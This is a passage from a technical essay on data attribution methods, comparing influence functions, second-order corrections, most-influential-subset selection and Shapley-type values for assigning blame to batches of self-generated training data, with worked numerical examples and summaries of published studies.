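Most of the error came from the curvature. The first-order formula keeps the removed group's contribution in H, as if the group were still helping to hold the parameters in place. A *Newton step* uses the curvature of the remaining data instead, and Koh and colleagues found that it predicted the actual effects closely. For c copies of one example, the relation between the two estimates is simple:

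Newton estimate = first-order estimate / (1 − c·h),

where h is the share of the curvature that one copy supplies. Koh and colleagues derived this for classifiers, but the algebra is the same for the four batches, where h is 1/5. One batch gets 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, and all four get 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. Both are exact because the loss is quadratic.

The formula also shows how rankings can fail. Suppose an unrelated group has a first-order score of 0.3 and supplies only a tenth of the curvature in its own direction. Its Newton estimate is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33, well below the 0.8 of the four copies, although its first-order score was nearly twice theirs. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the two estimates were poorly correlated, and other data in which they had opposite signs. They could not explain why first-order scores worked so much better on real datasets than the theory guaranteed,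 and asked whether this would also hold for neural networks.

One case study by Koh and colleagues is close to the problem of blaming batches, because its groups were sources of data. They estimated how much each crowdworker who wrote sentences for a language-understanding dataset influenced the model's test performance. The rank correlation between these estimates and the influence measured by retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. How much a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, so the largest batch in a developer's log is not necessarily the one that mattered most.

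Newton steps are the obvious replacement for summed scores, but they take more computation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) points out that each new group needs its own Hessian inversion, and that a group's estimate is no longer the sum of its members' estimates. Newton steps are also not exact for general losses. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that removing k random examples out of n gives an average error of at least the order of kd/n², where d is the number of parameters. The error shrinks quickly with more data but grows with the size of the group and of the model.

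### Two second-order corrections

The first-order estimate combines two linear approximations, one of how the model's parameters change with the weights of the data and one of how the target behaviour changes with the parameters. Researchers have tried replacing each with a nonlinear approximation.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, corrected the first line. They expanded the path of the parameters one term further, since the next term, negligible for one example out of thousands, grows with the square of the fraction removed. In the four-batch example, removing a total weight of s lowers θ by

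s/25 + s²/125 + s³/625 + …

With s = 4, the terms are 0.16, 0.128, 0.1024 and so on, and they sum to 0.8. Keeping the first two gives 0.288, which is still far too small, because the series converges slowly when overlap is heavy.

When Basu and colleagues removed half the training data for logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%. On a small neural network with two hidden layers, both the original and the corrected formula underestimated the effects of removing data, and neither correlated significantly with them.

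Heo and colleagues left the parameter estimate alone and corrected the second line. Their target f is a quantity to minimise, usually a held-out loss. Let δᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ be the estimated shift in the parameters from removing example i, and let δ_S be the sum of these shifts over a group S. A second-order expansion of f gives

change in f ≈ ∇fᵀδ_S + ½ δ_Sᵀ H_f δ_S,

where H_f is the Hessian of the target. The first term is the usual sum of individual influences. Because δ_S is itself a sum, the second term splits into contributions from pairs:

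½ Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(i, j), with κ(i, j) = δᵢᵀ H_f δⱼ.

If f curves upward in every direction, κ is positive when two examples shift the model in similar ways, as measured by f, negative when the shifts oppose each other, and zero when they are unrelated. When examples are added rather than removed, the first-order term changes sign but the pairwise term does not, because reversing both shifts leaves their product unchanged.

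#### Equal and different labels

In two-class logistic regression, the gradient for an example with input x and label y is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. The factor p − y is negative if the label is 1 and positive if it is 0. For two similar inputs, κ is therefore positive when the labels agree and negative when they differ.

When two nearly identical emails are both labelled as spam, a model that has trained on one has little to learn from the other. The pairwise term is positive, which raises the predicted loss after adding both and so reduces the predicted benefit. If one email is spam and the other is legitimate, the model can learn from the pair where the boundary between the classes lies. The pairwise term is then negative and increases the predicted benefit. Heo and colleagues derived the same pattern for deep classifiers with many classes and found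 it in image data. The lowest average κ came from pairs of different classes that looked alike, and the highest came from pairs within a single class.

#### What the pairwise term leaves uncorrected

The pairwise term does little to correct the estimate for the four batches. When the target is θ itself, it has no curvature, so the pairwise term is zero and the estimate stays at 0.16. Suppose the developer instead uses a curved target, the loss ½(θ − 1)² on a held-out answer that shows the habit. Removing all four batches raises this loss from 0.02 to 0.5, an increase of 0.48. The first-order estimate of the increase is 0.032, and the pairwise term raises it to 0.045. Almost all the error remains because the formula still uses a change in θ of 0.16, when the actual change is 0.8.

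For a held-out answer without the habit, with loss ½θ², the pairwise correction makes the estimate worse. Removing the batches lowers this loss by 0.32. The first-order estimate is a fall of 0.128, and the pairwise term reduces it to 0.115. This may help explain the exception that Koh and colleagues found. When removal lowers a loss, the loss's curvature and the underestimated parameter shift cause errors in opposite directions, so the sum of individual influences can overestimate or underestimate the fall.

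#### Tests of the pairwise estimator

The pairwise estimator does much better at ranking groups. Heo and colleagues tested it on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. They built groups of similar examples and retrained the model without each group. Their estimator had the highest rank correlation with the actual effects in all six settings, and beat first-order influence by as much as 0.67. Adding the correction from Basu and colleagues either made little difference or gave much worse results. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a neural network's parameters may not change smoothly as the weights on the data change.

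They also used the formula to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They selected 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for each of seven tasks. Their procedure added one example at a time and penalised candidates that resembled those already chosen. The resulting models averaged 66.85 across the tasks, compared with 63.00 for random selection and 57.31 for selection by summed influence. The method scored highest on five of the seven tasks.

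Selecting examples by summed influence did worse than selecting them at random on six tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, summed influence scored 19.35 and random selection scored 46.75. A smaller experiment with handwritten digits suggests why. There, the examples with the highest individual scores came mostly from a few digits, and a model cannot learn to recognise digits that rarely appear in its training data.

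This is good evidence that overlap matters when choosing data for a fairly large language model. It is weaker evidence about blame, because Heo and colleagues did not remove groups from Llama's training data and check the predicted effects. Their retraining tests covered only small models and reported rankings, which can be right even when the predicted effect sizes are far off.

### Opposite effects inside one group

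A group can also have a small total effect because its members' effects cancel. Adding one clean batch with loss ½θ² to the four carriers moves the trained value of θ toward 0, to 2/3 (about 0.667). Removing two carriers and the clean batch together leaves θ unchanged, since the other two carriers and the penalty also give 2/3. The first-order estimate for this group is also exactly zero. Yet removing only the two carriers would have lowered θ to 0.5, and removing only the clean batch would have raised it to 0.8.

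Here the sum is correct but misleading, because a developer who takes a group score of zero to mean "harmless" would miss two batches that teach the habit.

In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden differences in image classifiers. They took random groups, each containing 10% of a set of handwritten digits, and split each group into two clusters by how the examples shifted the model. In one group they examined closely, the clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. Across 100 groups, the two clusters' patterns of influence were almost unrelated on average.

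Choi and colleagues then corrected for curvature and gave each cluster its own weight in the estimate. For a classifier of dogs and fish, R², which measures how well the predicted sizes match, rose from 0.891 with a single weight for the whole group to 0.945 with two. For ResNet-9 it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. They compared these predictions with a version of the trained model that had been adjusted for the removal, with a penalty for moving away from its original outputs and parameters, rather than with a model retrained from scratch. The results therefore support treating clusters within a group separately, but don't show how well the method would predict the effect of retraining.

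A batch of self-generated text could easily contain some examples that encourage a habit and others that discourage it. The batch's total score indicates whether deleting all of it would help, but removing only the examples that encourage the habit might help much more.

### Why the top two may not be the best two to remove

A small regression shows how the highest-scoring items can be the wrong ones to delete, even when each score is an exact removal effect.

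Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for a simple case, a line through the origin. Let rᵢ be the vertical distance from the fitted line to point i, positive if the point is above the line. Removing a set S lowers the slope by

(sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining points).

The numerator is a sum. The denominator measures how strongly the remaining points constrain the line, and it shrinks with every point removed.

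Consider five points, two of them at A and two at B. The fitted slope is 2.

| Point | x | y | xr | x² | Fall in slope if one point is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (two copies) | 3 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3/15 = 0.2 |
| B (two copies) | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5/23 = 0.217 |
| C | 2 | −4 | −16 | 4 | −16/20 = −0.8 |

The two copies of B have the highest individual scores, but removing both lowers the slope by 10/22, or 0.455, while removing both copies of A lowers it by 6/6, or 1. One copy of A keeps the slope almost as high as two do, but removing both leaves little to offset C's effect on the slope.

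In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) call this *amplification*. They prove that in linear regression, removing all c copies of a point always has more than c times the effect of removing one, and that the ratio of the two effects has no upper limit. The ratio is 5 for the two copies of A and 0.8/0.05 = 16 for the four identical batches.

The opposite problem is *cancellation*, where removing two points does less than removing one of them. It requires a model with at least two parameters, so this example fits a line with an intercept as well as a slope to the points (−2, −10), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 2). The target is the predicted value at x = 0, which is −1.6 with all five points. Removing the leftmost point raises it by 1.8, and removing the rightmost point raises it by 0.6. These are the two largest increases from removing any single point. Removing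 both raises it by only 1.6.

With all five points present, the rightmost point lies below the fitted line and pulls the prediction down. Removing the leftmost point tilts the line so that the rightmost point lies above it and pulls the prediction up. Similarly, a batch's examples might weaken a habit in a model that has it strongly and strengthen it in a model that barely has it.

#### Rescoring after each removal

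One remedy is to remove the highest-scoring item, refit the model, rescore the remaining items and repeat. Hu and colleagues proved that this solves some cases of cancellation for pairs. In their experiments, including those with a small neural network, it also found sets with greater influence than a single round of scoring did.

The procedure doesn't solve amplification. In the example with A, B and C, it removes a copy of B first. After refitting, A scores highest, and removing one copy of A lowers the slope to 1.43. This is better than removing both copies of B, which leaves a slope of 1.55. But removing the best pair lowers the slope to 1, and the procedure can't reach that pair without putting the copy of B back.

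Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast way to get the exact answer for problems with this kind of ratio. Their method starts with a guess η for the largest possible fall in the slope. It scores each point as xr + ηx², chooses the points with the highest scores, calculates the actual fall from removing them, and uses that as the next η. For pairs in the example, η = 0 selects the two copies of B, which gives η = 0.455. The scores are then about 7.1 for A and 5.5 for B, so the next choice is both copies of A. This gives η = 1, and the choice no longer changes. The method took less than a fifth of a second to choose 100,000 points out of a million.

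They applied it to seven randomised trials of microcredit. Removing a single observation changed the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and removing 15 was enough to change it in all seven. Step-by-step removal often came close to the largest possible change but selected different observations. In a trial from Mongolia, step-by-step removal could not reverse an early selection, and the gap between its result and the largest possible change widened as the sets grew.

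So two deletion plans can work almost equally well while removing different data. This matters a great deal if the selected batches are supposed to be the ones that caused the problem, though it hardly matters to a developer who only wants to repair the model. The exact method doesn't resolve this for language models, because it requires the effect to be such a ratio, and training a neural network does not generally produce one.

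### From single examples to whole batches

The loss on a batch is the sum of the losses on its examples, so its first-order score is the sum of their scores. Splitting one of the four batches into two halves gives each half 0.02, and the total stays at 0.04. First-order scores therefore meet the requirement that a verdict should not depend on how someone divided the log. They do so because they leave out interactions, which is also why they can fail to predict the effect of removing batches together. Merging two overlapping batches makes the interaction between them part of the merged batch's exact removal effect but does not change the first-order total.

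The derivation itself applies less well to self-training. It assumes that training has reached the minimum of a fixed loss and that the Hessian there is positive definite, so the loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Self-training fits the first assumption even less well, because each batch enters at a particular time and later updates build on the weights that resulted from it.

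#### Following the actual updates

A method called MAGIC avoids these assumptions by differentiating through the actual sequence of updates. It still makes a first-order approximation, so one set of scores gives a prediction for every subset. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes earlier predictions of this kind as nearly perfect.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that the accuracy of summed influence scores depends heavily on the length of training. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text and four kinds of synthetic arithmetic data. They scored blocks of 512 tokens, removed sets of blocks, retrained, and compared the summed scores with the actual changes in loss. Over stretches of 100 updates in the larger model, the median rank correlation was at least 0.86, and at least 0.99 in three of the four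 stretches. Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 updates, nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. After a fix, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.17, close to chance.

High correlations over short stretches mean that effects can be nearly additive when the model changes little. In the smaller model, each test removed only 1% of the blocks. Hu and colleagues object more generally that this kind of test makes its predictions by adding up individual scores, so a method may do well because it fits the assumption of additivity rather than because it captures how the data interact.

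Lee and colleagues also deleted whole families of data, which is closer to deleting a suspect batch. They started when the larger model could solve 17 of 200 test problems and continued training for eight passes over the data. The model reached 148 correct answers when they removed random blocks, but solved none when they removed the same amount of worked-example data. Yet the average score of a worked-example block was close to zero, because the family contained many of the most helpful blocks and many of the most harmful ones. Adding up those scores would have given little indication that the model depended entirely on this family.

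The comparison is limited because the scores came from short stretches of training on new blocks, whereas the deletions lasted for eight passes. The worked examples also used the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to answer. Still, the result fits the pattern in the four-batch example.

Rankings of individual blocks were also unstable. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the optimiser or the number of examples per update, the new ranking of the same blocks barely correlated with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). The differences between families persisted. If self-generated batches behave the same way, the influence of a single batch may hold only for the run in which it was measured, although findings about a type of batch may hold across runs.

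None of these studies tested a large model trained on batches of its own outputs. Lee and colleagues used much smaller models and fixed data, and the Llama-3.1-8B experiment selected examples without checking the predicted effects of removal. It is also unclear how often batches in a real self-training log amplify or cancel one another. A developer can check a particular deletion plan by retraining without the chosen batches, using enough random seeds, and comparing the result with the sum of the batches' scores. If v falls much further than the sum predicted, the batches probably overlap.

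## Shapley values for batches

Neither the removal effects nor the solo effects of the four identical batches add up to their combined effect of 0.8. *Shapley values* always add up to the combined effect. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, explain it by imagining people who contribute data to a shared model. The data arrive in random order, and each person receives whatever improvement their data make on arrival. A person's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For batches, this is

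φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(P with i) − v(P)],

where n is the number of batches and P is the set of batches that come before i. Many orders put the same batches before i, so the formula can also run over subsets:

φᵢ = the sum over all S without i of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The difference in square brackets is the *marginal contribution* of batch i to the set.

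With four identical batches, a batch's marginal contribution depends only on its position in the arrival order. It is 0.5 for the first batch, 0.167 for the second, 0.083 for the third and 0.05 for the last. Each batch is equally likely to be in each position, so its Shapley value is the average of these four contributions, 0.2. The solo effect is a batch's contribution when it arrives first, and the removal effect is its contribution when it arrives last.

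Overlap still lowers a batch's Shapley value, but much less than it lowers the batch's removal effect. Each of n identical batches has a Shapley value of 1/(n + 1), n times its removal effect.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

The usual argument for the Shapley value rests on four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) minus v of the empty set.
- **Symmetry:** two batches that make the same marginal contribution to every set of other batches get the same score.
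- **Null player:** a batch that never changes v gets 0.
- **Linearity:** if the target behaviour is a weighted sum of two measures, each batch's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for those measures.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. Any v that is 0 when no batches are present can be written as a weighted sum of simple pieces, each equal to 1 if every batch in some set T is present and 0 otherwise. For a single piece, batches outside T score 0 by the null-player axiom, and each batch in T scores 1/|T| by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, the scores for v must be the weighted sum of the scores for the pieces.

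Suppose batch A or batch B alone is enough to produce a habit, so v is 1 if either is present. Then v is the piece for A plus the piece for B, minus the piece for A and B together. A gets 1 from its own piece and 0 from B's, and loses 1/2 from the joint piece, so its Shapley value is 1/2. B also gets 1/2.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argues that this uniqueness removes the ambiguity about which attribution framework to use. That is true for anyone who accepts the axioms, but the theorem is about how to turn the values of v into scores. It does not show that the scores correspond to a causal fact.

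Symmetry and the null-player axiom are reasonable requirements for any measure of causal contribution. Efficiency is harder to justify, because the effects of overlapping causes do not generally add up. In the four-batch example, adding a batch never raises v by 0.2. That number is the average result of four different experiments, weighted equally because of the efficiency axiom. *Beta Shapley* (2021) calls efficiency inessential in machine learning and questions whether it can be verified in practice.

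### Splitting a batch

In the case where A or B alone is enough, suppose the developer logs B as two batches without changing the training content, and each of the two is also enough alone. Whichever of the three batches comes first in an order gets the full 1. Each is first in a third of the orders, so A's Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and B's two parts together get 2/3.

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*. They take a dataset, add an exact copy of it, and train by minimising the average loss, so that the copy doesn't affect the model. Every original example then gets the same score as its copy, and the originals' total is half what it was before. They are concerned about payment, because a company that packages other people's data could claim half the value just by duplicating it.

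Splitting a batch can shift the scores even when no data is copied. If the developer divides one of the four identical batches into two halves, each half has a Shapley value of about 0.113. Together the halves have 0.225, compared with 0.2 for the undivided batch, and each of the other three batches drops from 0.2 to 0.192. The shift is fairly small here, but it violates the requirement that a verdict not depend on record-keeping.

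The direction of the shift is predictable when batches overlap. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2022) studies cases with diminishing returns, where a contributor adds less to a larger set. It proves that a contributor who duplicates its data and poses as two contributors never lowers its total Shapley value. In the paper's example, a contributor adds 3 when alone, 2 when one of two others is present, and 1 when both are. Its Shapley value is 2, and duplicating itself once raises its total to 7/3. As it adds more copies, the total approaches 3, the amount it adds when alone.

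Paying people according to Shapley values gives them a reason to split their data. When the values are used to assign blame instead, a team could reduce its share by merging its own batches into one.

### Scoring batches in the order they were applied

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues drop the symmetry axiom. Their *asymmetric Data Shapley* sorts the data into ordered groups and counts only the orders in which earlier groups come before later ones. Within a group, it still averages over all orders. The scores in each group sum to the value that the group adds to all the data before it.

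For data that arrive over time, Zheng and colleagues make each period a group. In a log with one batch per update, every group has one member, so only one order remains. The score of batch t is then

v(first t batches) − v(first t − 1 batches).

When batches are credited in the order the model trained on them, a batch's credit is the change in the target behaviour between the versions of the model saved just before and just after it. A developer can measure this without retraining. Splitting a batch into pieces also changes this credit less than it changes Shapley values. Suppose either A or B alone would produce the full behaviour. If A came first, A gets 1 and B gets 0, however many pieces B is split into.

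The drawback is that the scores now depend on the order of the batches. If B came first, A gets 0. The first of the four identical batches gets 0.5 and the last gets 0.05. If the habit counts as present only when θ reaches 0.65, the second batch gets the whole score, because θ reaches that threshold during its update. The first batch then gets nothing, although it is a cause under the NESS test.

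These scores help a developer decide which version of the model to restore. They are a poor guide to which data to filter out, because the model would have learned the habit just as well from the last batch if that batch had come first.

Another reason to respect the order is that one batch may have helped to produce another. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ordinary Shapley value averages over subsets that conflict with how the data were made, such as synthetic data without its source data. Most subsets of a self-training log have this problem, because every batch after the first came from a model that earlier batches had changed. (What the later batches would otherwise have contained is a separate problem in defining v.) In the paper's experiments, ignoring these dependencies moved value from useful source data to redundant derived data. Using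 order-aware scores to choose datasets for multi-stage fine-tuning of a language model also produced better final models than the benchmark methods did.

### Banzhaf and Beta values

Other researchers keep symmetry and give up efficiency. The result is a family of scores called *semivalues*. Each is an average of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on how many other batches are present. The removal effect and the solo effect are both members of this family. For four identical batches, the scores are as follows:

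| Score | Weight on 0, 1, 2 and 3 other batches | Each batch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A Beta value | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.272 | 1.087 |
| Shapley value | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.125, 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.1625 | 0.65 |
| Removal effect | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The *Banzhaf value* gives every subset the same weight. It is the average effect of adding a batch when each other batch has a 50% chance of being present. The self-influence scores that Meeus and colleagues measured used the same 50% chance, so they estimate a Banzhaf value.

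This choice limits the effect of noise. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that, among all semivalues, equal weights tolerate the largest errors in v before the ranking of two items can reverse. With twenty batches, the Shapley value puts 5% of a batch's score on the comparison between that batch alone and no batches, so a large error in either measurement makes the score badly wrong. The Banzhaf value gives that comparison a weight of 1/524,288.

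Banzhaf values also differ in that when a developer splits a batch in two, the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole. In Han and colleagues' example, the contributor's total Banzhaf value is 2 both before and after duplication. But a second copy lowers the total to 1.5, and the other batches' scores can change even after a single split. Where A or B alone is enough, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. If the developer logs B as two batches that are each sufficient, B's total stays at 1/2 but A's score falls to 1/4, below its Shapley value of 1/3.

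*Beta values* let the user choose how much weight to put on small sets, and the version in the table favours them. With diminishing returns, a batch adds more to a small set, so its effect is easier to distinguish from noise. In the four-batch example, an error of 0.05 in v would hide the last batch's contribution but hardly affect the first's. According to *Beta Shapley*, these scores did better than leading alternatives at finding wrongly labelled examples and at choosing which data to add or remove.

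Someone can check whether a label is wrong by looking at the example, but there is no similar way to check whether a batch deserves 0.272 or 0.1625 of the blame. A developer about to delete one batch from a finished log cares about sets close to the full one, but semivalues that favour small sets give these nearly full sets the least weight.

### How the choice of v changes the scores

All these scores are only as definite as v is. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* that computing v requires many decisions that the training task does not settle. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), they measure how much three of these decisions matter.

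Analysts must choose how to treat very small training sets. A procedure designed for a thousand records may not work on five, so an analyst might add regularisation or treat the model as untrained. One widely used software package ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default. These choices don't affect the model trained on all the data, but they change the marginal contributions in small sets. Diehl and Wilson scaled the scores to average 1 and found that, on a credit dataset, varying the cut-off for "too small" between zero and 10% of the data could change the median example's score by about 5.

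Another decision is the scale of the performance measure. Mean squared error and its square root rank all models identically, yet they give different Shapley values. A small case shows how this can change who gets the most blame. With three batches, the difference between the Shapley values of batches 1 and 2 is

½ × {[v(1) − v(2)] + [v(1 and 3) − v(2 and 3)]}.

Suppose the habit appears in 40% of answers after training on batch 1 alone, 20% after batch 2 alone, 60% after batches 1 and 3, and 70% after batches 2 and 3. Batch 1's Shapley value is then higher than batch 2's by ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.05. Now suppose the developer counts a prompt only if two independent answers to it both show the habit. If the rate is the same for every prompt, this squares each figure. The difference becomes ½ × (0.12 − 0.13) = −0.005, so batch 2 now has the higher value, even though both measures rank the four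 models in the same order.

The remaining decision was how to weigh false positives against false negatives in a classifier. Across all datasets and all three decisions, the analyst's choice determined whether 2% to 5% of the examples survived a filter that removed the lowest-scoring 10%. Diehl and Wilson also give algorithms that search a set of defensible definitions for the one that most favours a chosen group, and someone who wanted to protect a batch could use the same approach.

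Banzhaf rankings were much less sensitive than Shapley rankings to the treatment of small sets, but about as sensitive to the other two decisions. Removal effects are a simpler score, with the advantage that they don't depend on small sets at all and keep the same ranking under any change of scale that preserves the order of the models. However, they have all the problems that overlap causes.

Routine data cleaning can also change the values assigned to records. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, deleted some entries from nine tables and filled the gaps in twelve ways. Both the values and the ranks changed, even for records with no missing entries. In one comparison of Shapley rankings under two ways of handling the gaps, Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings) was only 0.32.

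For a language model, the choice of optimiser may be more important. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated Shapley values for the same data and model by retraining on random subsets with both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which rescales each step according to past gradients. The correlation between the two sets of values was 0.058. Random variation between runs may explain part of the disagreement, but a correlation so close to zero makes it hard to treat a Shapley value as a property of the data alone. A developer should at least compute v with the training procedure that produced the model.

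### Scoring one actual training run

Retraining on subsets has another drawback for someone investigating a particular model, because it averages over random seeds and many hypothetical models. *In-Run Data Shapley*, a method from Wang, Mittal and colleagues, instead divides up the changes that occurred during the actual run.

The method defines a separate version of v for each training step. This v is how much the loss on a chosen target text would have changed if the step had started from the same weights but used only some of its examples. The method then computes each example's Shapley value for the step and adds up these values over the run. The values within a step sum to the actual change in loss, so the values for the whole run sum to the total change.

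Trying every subset at every step would be far too slow, so Wang and colleagues approximate. Counting a fall in the target's loss as positive, the score of example z in one step is roughly

η ∇ℓ(target)·∇ℓ(z) − (η²/2) ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H Σⱼ ∇ℓ(zⱼ),

where η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian of the target's loss, and the sum runs over all the examples in the step. The first term measures whether learning from z also helps with the target. The second reduces the score when other examples in the step push the same way.

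For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ takes one training step on four identical examples, each with loss ½(θ − 1)². It starts from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the target has the same loss function. Each example's gradient is −1, so θ moves to 0.4 and the target's loss falls by 0.32, from 0.5 to 0.18. The first term gives each example 0.1, which adds up to 0.4. The second term subtracts 0.02 from each, leaving 0.08 each and the correct total of 0.32. If the next step uses the same four examples, each gets 0.029, because θ is already closer to 1.

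In-Run Data Shapley shares credit equally between copies within a step but favours whichever step came first. If each logged update is a single step on a single batch, the batch's score is the change in the target during that update, which is also what asymmetric Data Shapley gives for the same log. In-run scores are therefore most useful for dividing blame among the examples inside a batch.

Retraining shows what a model would be like if it had never seen some of the data. In-run scores explain how the data shaped one particular model, which is useful when results vary as much between random seeds as Nautiyal's did. They hold the rest of the run fixed, so in the calculation, leaving an example out of step 3 doesn't change where step 4 begins. The scores therefore don't account for later data making up for the missing example, and they don't directly predict what another run would do without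 the data.

Shapley values can still help with cleaning data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and found that around 16% of the texts had negative scores. After they removed those texts and retrained, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Using influence functions to choose which texts to remove also helped, though slightly less. Like Xiao and Aranguri's retraining, this experiment tests the scores as a group rather than one by one.

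*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that the method needs the target data before training starts, but people usually discover a bad habit after training. Wang and colleagues suggest saving intermediate versions of the model and approximating the scores from those, which should be feasible when a log already stores every update.

The original formulas also assume SGD, but developers mostly train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. Wang and colleagues used SGD scores as an approximation and reported that this worked well in practice. Ding and colleagues found that such scores correlated poorly with actual contributions under Adam, at about 0.11 in one comparison and 0.74 in another. Their version for Adam reached a correlation of more than 0.99 and kept about 95% of normal training speed. They measured that correlation against the effects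 of single steps in the actual run, so it does not show that the scores would predict the result of retraining.

### Choosing data by Shapley value

Researchers have often used Shapley values to choose training data, keeping the highest-scoring items or discarding the lowest. In some studies this clearly beat random selection, and in others it did no better. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the method can fail. A log of n batches has 2ⁿ values of v but only n Shapley values, so very different v can produce the same scores. The paper proves that, for any list of scores and any two sets of data, some v with those scores makes the first set better and another makes the second set better. Without further assumptions about v, a rule that uses only the scores can do no better than guessing.

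Their example can be adapted to batches. Suppose a habit can appear in answers to questions about history, cooking and travel, which are equally common. In one log, batch 1 teaches the habit for history, batch 2 for cooking and batch 3 for travel. In another, batches 1 and 2 are copies that each teach it for both history and cooking, and batch 3 teaches it for travel. Every batch in both logs has a Shapley value of 1/3. Deleting batch 1 removes a third of the habit in the first log and none of it in the second. Deleting batches 1 and 3 leaves a third of the habit in the first log and two-thirds in the second.

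Wang and colleagues extend the result to removal effects and Banzhaf values, which also compress v into n numbers. They also show that Shapley values rank all the clean items at the top if swapping a bad item for a clean one never makes the model worse, whatever else is in the training set. A developer may therefore get a reliable ranking when separating batches that carry a habit from harmless ones, but choosing among several overlapping batches that all carry it is much harder.

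Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, reply that real training tasks have more structure than the worst case. They attribute the failures to measures such as overall accuracy, which combine many skills. Data that help with the same skill can all score highly, so selecting the top scores may fill the selection with duplicates. Their method computes Shapley values separately for each test example, then combines them so that data get less credit for improving on an example the more the chosen data already cover it. Averaging the separate values would give back the original scores, because Shapley values are linear. The method substantially improved selection across a variety of datasets and models.

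In the example with three kinds of prompt, separate scores would also show the overlap that the overall scores hid. For history questions alone, batch 1 has a Shapley value of 1 in the first log, while batches 1 and 2 have 1/2 each in the second.

### The cost of computing them

An exact Shapley value requires v for every subset of the log, which means 16 values for four batches and 1,048,576 for twenty. The log supplies a few of these values, and each of the others needs several new training runs. Removal effects for twenty batches need only 21 values.

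Sampling random orders reduces the cost, though less than one might hope. Jia and colleagues give a standard guarantee for this method. If v lies between 0 and 1, then

(2n/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

random orders are enough to keep the combined error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.) For twenty batches, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 26,700 orders. Each order requires twenty values of v, or roughly 535,000 in total, which is still half the cost of the exact calculation. The guarantee is cautious, and a rougher estimate would take far fewer runs. Jia and colleagues also found faster methods for large n, but those still require many rounds of retraining.

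### Dividing a fixed total

The Shapley value is best suited to cases where there is something to divide. Jia and colleagues were building a system with a large American hospital in which patients would submit medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the payments would go to the patients. Such a system needs efficiency because the shares must add up to the money available.

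Sometimes the shares of blame must add up to a fixed total. Suppose four teams each supplied one of the four identical batches and must split the $800,000 cost of repairing the model. At $1 million per unit of v, Shapley values assign each team $200,000, which covers the bill exactly. Charging by removal effects would raise only $200,000 in total, and charging by solo effects would raise $2 million. Scaling up the removal effects would work here, but not when either batch A or batch B alone is enough, because both removal effects are then zero. The other axioms also suit a bill. A team that supplied harmless arithmetic exercises pays nothing, and the charge for two separate habits is the sum of the charges for each.

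The splitting problem is also easier to manage in this setting. If the shares are divided among teams, each team's data can count as one unit, however many batches it spans. The teams would need to agree on this, and on how to measure v, before anyone computes the shares. A self-training log often has no natural equivalent of teams, and grouping similar batches into clusters helps only if the clusters are not arbitrary.

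Shapley values are much less useful for deciding what to delete. In the four-batch example, they add up correctly when the developer removes all four batches, but not when some remain:

| Batches deleted | Fall in v predicted by Shapley values | Actual fall in v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

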